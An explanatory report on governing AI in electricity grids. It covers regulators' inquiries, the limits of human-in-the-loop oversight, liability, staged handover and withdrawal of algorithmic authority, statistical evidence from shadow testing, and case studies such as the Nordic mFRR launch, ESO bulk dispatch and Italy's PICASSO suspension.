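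New York has started with an inventory of how its utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered an inquiry, which the headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls an audit. Electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to describe every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The commission will then compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI to judge whether they are adequate. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities will report twice a year, and the commission will use the results to decide what rules it needs.

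The order defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people have set. This covers both a program that predicts power cuts and one that opens a breaker. If a utility lists 50 systems and only two can act without approval, those two could be easy to miss. The commission would learn more if each entry stated the mode the system runs in, the largest action it can take and who can stop it. The order doesn't cover the state's whole grid, because FERC regulates the organisation that runs the transmission system.

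In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review, which would cover the level of human oversight of each system, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). This question is more pointed, but the answers would be of little use if "human oversight" can mean either studying a plan for ten minutes or clicking "accept" 200 times.

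### Does requiring a human make anyone accountable?

Supporters of requiring a human in the decision argue that a person provides a last check and can use information the algorithm doesn't have, such as a neighbouring operator's plan to take a line out of service. They also argue that somebody has to answer for the decision. Some decisions also involve choosing between people's interests. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better at moral judgment and at understanding context, which is persuasive when a system operator has to cut off one of two towns.

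*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) takes this side on generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content. The briefing would require a human "command broker" to make the final decision whenever generative AI is used in a critical system. It comes from a working group of control-system suppliers hosted by the International Society of Automation, but it isn't the society's official position.

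By contrast, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safer than it is. It cites Ben Green, who found no evidence that people can generally oversee algorithms well. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

Managers of a control room could buy an algorithm, decide that it will send instructions in batches of 200, and leave one operator on shift to approve them. If a bad instruction got through, the log would show that the operator approved it, even though the managers' choices caused the failure.

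The law can reward this arrangement. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A proposed EU law on AI liability would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to assign someone a nominal role.

A review of more than 100 studies found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the person, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone; otherwise, the pair tended to do better than either alone. If this holds for grids, an operator's approval will become less useful as algorithms improve.

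But an average score counts all mistakes equally. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 decisions and gets two wrong. The operator overrides five, correcting one mistake and making four good decisions worse, so the number of good decisions falls from 98 to 95. If the four bad overrides cost €2,000 each and the corrected mistake would have blacked out a city, the operator was still well worth having. We can't tell from the review how often operators catch mistakes of that kind.

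Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop", because in many AI systems nothing returns to the person after the decision. This is less of a problem on a grid, where measurements show the result of each action within seconds. Their practical advice is more useful: ask what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference.

An operator can meaningfully approve a switching plan with two minutes, a simulator and a phone line to the neighbouring control room. An operator who approves battery instructions in bulk can reasonably answer only for their total. When a reactor must connect within seconds, an operator has no time to intervene, so naming one as the overseer only gives investigators someone to blame.

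The two reasons for requiring a human therefore lead to different rules. An operator who serves as a last check must have enough time and information to refuse the algorithm's decision. The person held accountable must have had a real choice about how the algorithm would work, which for fast decisions usually means whoever approved its limits months earlier.

### Who pays for a wrong automatic action

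Suppose again that a damaged joint has lowered line B's limit to 900 MW, but the database still lists 1,000 MW. A supplier's algorithm restores 60 MW of wind, which leaves each line carrying 475 MW. Lightning then disconnects A, and all 950 MW moves to B. That is below the database limit but above the real one, so B disconnects too and the city loses power. Who answers for the blackout?

The regulator will normally turn to the system operator first. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that the rules US regulators set for critical services typically bind the companies that own and run the equipment, not their suppliers. A system operator that buys an algorithm to do the job still has a duty to run the grid safely.

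Customers may find it hard to recover their losses. In New York, a utility is generally liable for a power cut only if it was grossly negligent, meaning it failed to take even slight care. But in 1981, the state's highest court upheld a finding of gross negligence against Con Edison over the 1977 blackout of New York City, in a case brought by a grocery chain that had lost food and business. Ignoring a test report that predicted the failure might count as gross negligence, but one outdated number in a database might not.

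The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims over AI easier, but later withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal, partly because claimants would still have struggled to prove that the AI caused the harm. A separate revision of EU product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury or damage to private property from a defective product without proving negligence, but a factory can't use it to claim for a day's lost output.

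The system operator may then try to recover its costs from the supplier, but how much it can recover depends on their contract. If the blackout costs the system operator €40 million and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €2 million, the system operator must cover the other €38 million. The supplier knows the software best but has the least to lose, so the system operator shouldn't rely on the supplier's tests alone.

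Inside the company, responsibility should follow control:

| What the investigation finds | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The database had the wrong limit | The managers responsible for keeping the grid model up to date |
| The algorithm ignored a correct limit | The supplier, and whoever accepted its test results |
| The algorithm stayed within its authority, but that authority was too wide | The manager who approved it |
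| An operator had a clear warning and 15 minutes to act, but did nothing | The operator, unless poor staffing or a flood of alarms explains it |

To tell these cases apart, the system operator needs to record the software version, the data it used, the limits in force and the result of the runtime check for every action. Knuckey (2026), in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, an opinion column based largely on talks with suppliers, lists traceability as one of four requirements for reliable AI, and would let operators trace a suggestion back to its source documents. That helps, but an explanation the AI writes afterwards cannot replace a log of what it received and sent. Even with conventional equipment, Red Eléctrica and the power companies still disagreed about their shares of the blame long after the Iberian blackout.

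### Choosing a rule for authorisation

**A bright-line rule** permits or forbids automatic action depending on the type of AI. The suppliers' working group sorts systems into levels by how critical they are. In the top two levels, generative AI may only advise, while other machine learning may act by itself. In the lowest level, generative AI may also take limited actions. With such a rule, suppliers would know what they can build, and an inspector could check compliance quickly.

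The group bases this line on whether a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Determinism makes a system easier to test, but it doesn't make it safe. A neural network can give the same wrong answer every time, and Giraud and colleagues tested voltage predictions from networks of this kind.

In one of the briefing's own examples, an operator relies on a machine-learning forecast to decide how much power an electric-car charging station can use. The forecast is wrong, and the overloaded line disconnects. The forecast did not come from generative AI, so the bright line would have allowed the forecasting software to set the limit by itself.

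The briefing also describes a better idea from the nuclear industry, where engineers put a simpler device that they could test fully around control software that had become too complex to verify completely. A runtime check does the same for a grid algorithm, whether or not the algorithm is generative. The type of AI should affect how much testing a system needs, but the limits on its actions are a better basis for deciding what it may do.

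**Matching oversight to the function** avoids this problem. Sharma and Pursiainen would choose the mode of oversight for each task based on its complexity, the consequences of an error, the time available and the operator's workload, and would let a system change modes as conditions change. They also cite the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it in time. However, two honest people can classify the same task differently, and a system operator that wants to save money has a reason to choose the less demanding mode. The system operator should have to explain its choice to the regulator in writing.

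**A readiness assessment** helps a system operator find out what it is missing. *COGNITO*, a structured guide from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, takes grid companies through five steps, from finding a use for AI to choosing safeguards. It rates risk from 1 to 45, covers nine kinds of consequence, and has the company check whether it has set measurable thresholds for going ahead. That check would have improved several of the projects described earlier, including Volta.

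But COGNITO is a self-assessment with no mandatory checklist, so although it is good preparation for a review, it is a poor replacement for one. The team that wants the algorithm may also be the team that answers the questions. A single score can also hide a serious gap, since a company might score well on money, staff and data without ever having tested whether its operators can take over.

**Independent review** means that someone who doesn't benefit from approval examines the decision. This is the main strength of PRC-012-2 and why it is the best starting point for larger handovers. The review is weaker if the reviewer belongs to the same company as the owner or lacks the skills to question the tests. Few regulators have staff who understand both grid protection and machine learning, so several regulators may need to share a review team.

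Requiring outside review of every handover would also waste scarce experts' time on algorithms that can do little harm. A sensible test is whether the grid would stay within its limits both if the algorithm took its worst permitted action and if it failed to act at all. If engineers can show that it would, the system operator could authorise the handover itself and send the regulator its evidence. Otherwise, an outside reviewer should have to approve the handover first.

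In either case, one named senior manager should sign the authorisation. It should state which decisions the algorithm may make, which software version and limits it covers, what retraining it allows, and which operators have the time and the means to intervene. The manager needs the power to delay the project and pay for more tests. Without that power, the signature would be a formality, like an operator approving a batch of 200 instructions with one click.

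## Moving authority in stages and withdrawing it

The manager who signs a handover can grant authority in stages, moving the algorithm forward one mode at a time when the condition for that move is met, and back if a specified event occurs. People should agree on those events before the launch, because afterwards they will have savings and reputations to defend.

In an invented zone of a 400-kilovolt (kV) grid, operators switch ten shunt reactors by hand to keep the voltage below 420 kV. An algorithm is due to take over the switching. It makes 40 decisions a day, each time choosing to connect a reactor, disconnect one or do nothing. A decision counts as harmful if a simulator shows that it would have broken a voltage limit or N-1 security and that another choice would not have.

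### Four moves and the way back

| Move | Entry condition | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into shadow mode | A replay of two past years shows no harmful decision, and no command can reach a breaker | Control-room manager | A test command gets through to the control network |
| Shadow to approval mode | 180 days with the same software and no harmful decision | Control-room manager | The algorithm proposes a harmful action |
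| Approval to supervised automatic mode | 90 more days with no harmful proposal, the runtime check passes its own test, and crews pass the take-back test | Director of system operation | A harmful action reaches the grid, the check blocks three in 30 days, or crews fail a drill |
| Supervised to unattended automatic mode | A full year with no harmful action, and a safety case that doesn't rely on an operator | Director of system operation, after an outside review | A harmful action, three blocks in 30 days, or grid conditions outside the tested range |

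The zone skips advice mode because approval mode shows operators the same proposals and also tests the commands to the breakers. It may never need to move beyond supervised automatic mode, which already lets the algorithm act at its own speed while an operator watches and may notice a problem that develops slowly.

The manager must sign before the algorithm is given more authority. Any operator on shift can reduce that authority immediately, without approval, and the manager must sign again before it is restored. A simple fixed rule that connects a reactor at 417 kV stays active in every mode, so the emergency response doesn't have to wait for someone's approval after an operator reduces the algorithm's authority.

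The dates of the shadow test matter as well as its length. Voltage tends to be highest on sunny days with low demand, so a 180-day test from October to March could miss the weekends when voltage is hardest to control.

### What 7,200 harmless decisions show

An algorithm that makes 40 decisions a day will make 7,200 in 180 days of shadow mode. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions of 3 ÷ 7,200, or 1 in 2,400. A perfect six-month record is therefore still consistent with one harmful action every 60 days, or about six a year.

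A runtime check that independently stops 99% of harmful actions improves this a hundredfold:

2,400 × 100 = 240,000 decisions

240,000 ÷ 40 = 6,000 days, or about 16 years

Reaching the same figure through shadow mode alone would take 49 years.

Engineers also need evidence for the 99% figure. They can get it by giving the check 300 harmful actions in a test system, drawn at random from a realistic range. If the check stops all 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. The other figure is also a 95% bound, so confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90%. It will be lower still if neighbouring decisions are too similar for 7,200 of them to count as 7,200 independent tests.

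The 16 years depends most of all on the word "independently", because one faulty voltage meter can mislead both the algorithm and the check.

If *c* is the share of harmful actions whose cause also misleads the check, the share that gets through is c + (1 − c) × 0.01:

| Share that also misleads the check | Share that gets through | One harmful action every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 16 years |
| 1% | 2% | 8 years |
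| 10% | 11% | 18 months |
| 50% | 51% | 4 months |
| 100% | 100% | 60 days |

A shared cause in one case out of ten removes about nine-tenths of the benefit. The 300 test actions must therefore include sound decisions based on false data as well as bad decisions based on good data. The director should ask for the results of the two groups separately.

### Two launches that went in stages

In March 2025, the four Nordic system operators automated the choice of the slower reserves that restore frequency after AGC has acted. Statnett, Norway's system operator, described this as a move from 60-minute manual balancing to 15-minute automated balancing. The algorithm first ran in shadow mode with no operator involved. Fingrid (2024), the Finnish system operator, warned market participants that the shadow results came from a test system, used existing bids and didn't always give reliable prices.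 The four operators had planned to launch on 3 December 2024 but postponed the launch that October. *mFRR EAM*, a notice from the Nordic settlement company eSett, gives 4 March as the new date.

Statnett's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (2025) explains that the companies also bought more fast automatic reserve for the launch because introducing so many new tools and procedures at once created risks to the grid's security. They then cut the extra amount gradually during March. Statnett's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in April* (2025) describes continuous reassessment, with possible changes every week.

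According to Svenska kraftnät, Sweden's system operator, all four companies had to decide together to return to manual balancing, and the switch should take no more than three hours. Power producers had to keep their old systems ready to receive orders. Svenska kraftnät put extra staff on site day and night.

The plan's weak point was that it allowed a return only until 13:00 on 7 March, three days after the launch. Three days contain 288 quarter-hours, and by the rule of three, 288 quarter-hours without a fault are still consistent with a rate of up to about one fault a day.

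Some problems appeared later and outside the control rooms. FlexSource's *Elmarknadsrådet Meetings 1 and 2 2025 (Feb-May)*, a second-hand summary of Swedish market meetings, records that the power companies Vattenfall and Fortum received more orders than they expected. They reported more work for their own control centres and an unsustainable rate of wear on equipment. In the reactor zone, the equivalent problem would be worn breakers, which wouldn't show up in a count of harmful decisions.

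Britain's system operator, then called ESO, began bulk dispatch of batteries and small generating units on 12 December 2023, but had to pause part of the launch. Within eight days, the software had mistakenly created four expensive battery instructions, according to ESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2023). The cause was a combination of batteries that change output very quickly and prices of £9,999 per megawatt-hour, which hadn't come up in four months of testing.

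Operators were approving the batches, but their approval gave little protection because the screen didn't flag the four instructions correctly. ESO filed a formal error claim for one instruction on 14 December, but its *Operational Transparency Forum* (2024) acknowledged that ESO never sent the market the usual notice.

Modo Energy reported that ESO stopped bulk dispatch for batteries after three days and resumed it on 8 January. The fault couldn't affect the small generating units, because it depended on a combination of speed and price that occurs only among batteries. ESO could therefore withdraw the software's authority to dispatch batteries in bulk for about three and a half weeks and leave the rest of its authority in place. Before deploying the fix, ESO planned automated tests to confirm that it hadn't broken anything else.

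NESO has studied what worked and what went wrong with dispatch systems abroad to prepare for its next stage of automation. The Energy Networks Association's *Volta Qualitative Benchmarking and Impact Analysis* reports 20 recommendations and a roadmap to 2028 with key decision points. The decision points will be more useful if NESO states beforehand which results would make it stop.

### What to watch after the handover

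Once the reactor algorithm acts alone, engineers need to compare its results with a baseline. Idaho National Laboratory asks grid companies to record one before they start, since they can't prove an improvement without it. Engineers could use five measures to detect problems in the zone early.

**Blocked actions** test the shadow-mode result. At the worst rate consistent with that record, the algorithm would attempt a harmful action about once every 60 days. The chance of three or more attempts in 30 days would then be only 1.4%, so three blocks in that period return the zone to approval mode. A long period with no blocks could mean that the algorithm is doing well or that the check has stopped working. Engineers can test the check each week by sending a known bad action to a copy that isn't connected to the breakers.

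Near-violations show a change sooner than violations do because they are more frequent. Suppose a zone's voltage used to pass 416 kV in 10 quarter-hours a month and now does so in 25, without ever reaching the 420 kV limit. The algorithm may be running the zone closer to the limit, but the weather could also be responsible, so engineers should compare the figures with those of a similar zone that operators still control by hand.

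**Drift in grid conditions** can make good test results irrelevant. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that data centres in the area run by PJM, a system operator in the eastern United States, dropped 3,000 MW of demand within seconds. A sudden loss of demand leaves lines lightly loaded and raises the voltage. An algorithm that finished its tests before such data centres arrived would have no record of coping with this kind of loss. The zone's operators should log the range of demand, solar output and line arrangements that the tests covered, and use approval mode whenever the grid is outside that range. If the hours outside that range grow from 1% of the year to 5%, the tests need extending.

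Each override needs to be simulated, like the disagreements in shadow mode, to check whether the operator was right to step in. If so, the algorithm's action counts as harmful even though it did no damage. If not, the crew may need a better display or more training.

Drill results show whether the operators' part of the safety case still holds. If crews start to fail them, going back to approval mode also restores some of the crews' practice.

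Counts like these are hard to interpret unless we know how often the algorithm was in use. Washington's metro restored automatic driving on one line in December 2024. By late January, trains had stopped beyond the correct point at a station 133 times, and 119 of those overruns (89%) happened in automatic mode, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Trains' *DC Metrorail seeks return to automated train operation* reported that officials had expected automatic driving to prevent most overruns. If automatic trains made 89% of the stops, their overrun rate was the same as that of manual trains, but if they made only half, it was about 8.5 times as high.

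The metro kept automatic driving in service while it looked for the cause. It identified two buttons that drivers may have been pressing at the wrong time, and changed its instructions. The safety commission then visited a training class unannounced to confirm that instructors were teaching the new rule. Such a visit is a good way to check whether a company has carried out its remedy, but only later overrun figures could show whether the remedy worked.

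### Which changes void the evidence

The evidence from shadow mode has three parts: the recorded grid conditions, the algorithm's decisions in those conditions, and the simulator's evaluation of each decision. When something changes, the amount of work that must be repeated in the zone depends on which of these parts the change affects.

| Change | What it voids | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grid model | The verdicts, and the decisions if the algorithm uses the same model | All 7,200 cases, in the simulator |
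| Retraining | The decisions | The 7,200 cases and some that the developers haven't seen, then 180 days in shadow mode |
| Large new power station, battery site or data centre | The conditions | The 7,200 cases with the new site added, then 90 days in approval mode |
| New runtime check, or new source of data for it | The 99% figure | The test with 300 harmful actions |
| Fewer operators or a new shift pattern | The drill results | The take-back test |

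A corrected grid model is the easiest change to handle, because a computer can rerun the cases overnight. The zone should stay in approval mode until the results are available. If the rerun shows that some of the 7,200 decisions were harmful, the algorithm never met the condition for leaving shadow mode and has to return to it.

A retrained version should repeat the full 180-day test in shadow mode. Thirty days without a harmful action would cover only 1,200 decisions and put the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions at 1 in 400, or one every ten days. The old version can stay in control during the test, which limits retraining to about twice a year. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the zone should return to approval mode while the new version finishes its test.

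New generation is the hardest to test for, since no past record includes it. Simulated cases depend on guesses about how the new plant will behave, and the 90 days in approval mode are meant to test those guesses. Thousands of rooftop solar installations might together justify a new test even though no single one does, so the zone could require a test once the capacity added since the last one passes a limit, such as 10% of local generating capacity.

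### Why authority is hard to take away

Italy's experience with PICASSO, a European platform that shares automatic frequency reserves between countries, shows how a saving can become a problem. The platform chooses among reserve bids every four seconds. Terna, the Italian transmission system operator, joined on 19 July 2023 (Harreman, 2024, *PICASSO and its problems*), and extreme price spikes followed. *Report on the formation of imbalance prices* (2024), by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, found that in 43% of the intervals when Terna needed to reduce generation automatically, it needed more reserve than it had bought in advance. The average shortfall was 307 MW.

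Before Terna joined, such a shortfall would have caused unplanned flows across the border until slower, manual reserves corrected them. After it joined, PICASSO kept accepting foreign bids, whatever they cost. ARERA also found that Terna had been buying less reserve for at least three years, possibly because an incentive scheme rewarded it for lower costs. ARERA did not object to the reduction itself, provided Terna still met the minimum. But a reserve margin that had been adequate for the old process was too small for the new one, which made shortfalls expensive.

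Terna suspended its participation at ARERA's request on 15 March 2024 (ENTSO-E, 2024), almost eight months after joining and five months after ARERA opened its inquiry. Frequency control within Italy was already automatic, so Terna's operators didn't have to take over by hand. Returning took much longer, some 20 months from the suspension. ARERA had to review changes to the grid code (ARERA, *Deliberazione 29 luglio 2025 364/2025/R/eel*, 2025), and GME's *Reconnection to aFRR platform* (2025) announced trial runs with market participants. GME's *Results* (2026) dates the reconnection to 25 November 2025.

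The prospect of a long absence gives managers reason to hesitate before withdrawing anything. ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026) puts PICASSO's economic benefit across all its members at more than €464 million in 2025, so staying out can mean forgoing some of that benefit. If everyone accepted a threshold for withdrawal before the launch, the decision would be faster and less personal.

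Managers could use up the reactor zone's margin in a similar way. Operators used to hold the voltage near 408 kV because they needed time to react. The algorithm reacts faster, so managers let it run the zone at 414 kV and pay fewer power stations to absorb reactive power. If the voltage then climbs by 1 kV a minute, operators have six minutes before it reaches the 420 kV limit, instead of the 12 they had at 408 kV. If they need eight minutes to take over, they can't do so safely until the extra power stations are running again, which may take hours.

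One remedy is to reduce the margin slowly. ESO did this with a different margin in 2024, when it lowered the minimum inertia, the energy in spinning machines that slows changes in frequency. It planned to keep the first reduction in place for at least eight weeks before making the second (*Operational Transparency Forum*, 2024). The operator should also keep contracts that let it restore the zone's old margin at short notice.

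Staff are harder to restore than reserves. If ten zones like this one become automatic, returning them to manual control would require operators to make 400 decisions a day. At five minutes each, that is 33 hours of work a day, which requires two extra desks around the clock and about ten trained people. If those people left after the handover, replacing them could take a year or more.

The amount of work may also have grown in the meantime. In its plans for 2024, ESO expected changes to its tools and markets to raise daily instructions from perhaps 100 to 450 and cut the time for each from 45 seconds to 10. At the old speed, 450 instructions would take more than five and a half hours, compared with 75 minutes for 100. NESO has since added people to its control-room shifts while improving its dispatch algorithms. This leaves it with more options than cutting staff as soon as the software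 works.

Washington's metro switched to manual driving after a collision killed nine people in June 2009, and it did not return all lines to automatic driving until June 2025. The train-control system had failed to detect a stopped train (Railway Age, *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, 2025), but investigators eventually cleared the automatic driving system itself (Trains, *DC Metrorail gets approval to restore automated operation*). Metro announced a partial return for April 2015, at first only for eight-car trains (statement reprinted in PoPville, *Smoother Rides Coming to the Red Line Monday*, 2015), but later had to seek approval again. Drivers still take over in bad weather or when crews are on the track. A press report that davinp reposted on a railway forum describes traffic controllers under intense stress from work that computers had done for decades.

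A supplier can also make withdrawal difficult. If only the supplier can restore the previous version or read the algorithm's logs, the system operator needs the supplier's help when the two may be arguing about who caused the problem. NESO lists suppliers whose priorities differ from its own among the main risks to its technology plans, and scores the impact at 4, against 2 for every other risk in the table. The zone's contract should give the system operator its own copy of each approved version, the right to refuse updates and full access to the logs.

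The old tools also have to remain available. When ESO launched its new platform, it kept the existing systems running and could still use them for units that hadn't moved across. But ESO's *First stages of Open Balancing Platform go live* sets out a plan to replace those systems by 2027. After that, withdrawing authority will mean going back to an earlier version of the new platform, and a fault in both versions would leave operators with no other system to use.

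The reactor zone can look for these obstacles by withdrawing the algorithm for one week a year. Operators would make all 280 decisions with the old tools, the current rota and no help from the supplier. If ten zones are automatic, operators should take back all ten together in at least one exercise, since a faulty update could disable them all at once. Managers can bring in extra staff and reserves if the exercise starts to go wrong, but they should record what they had to add. If the zone can't get through the week without that help, withdrawal shouldn't count as a safeguard in its safety case until the system operator has paid for the missing people, margin or tools.
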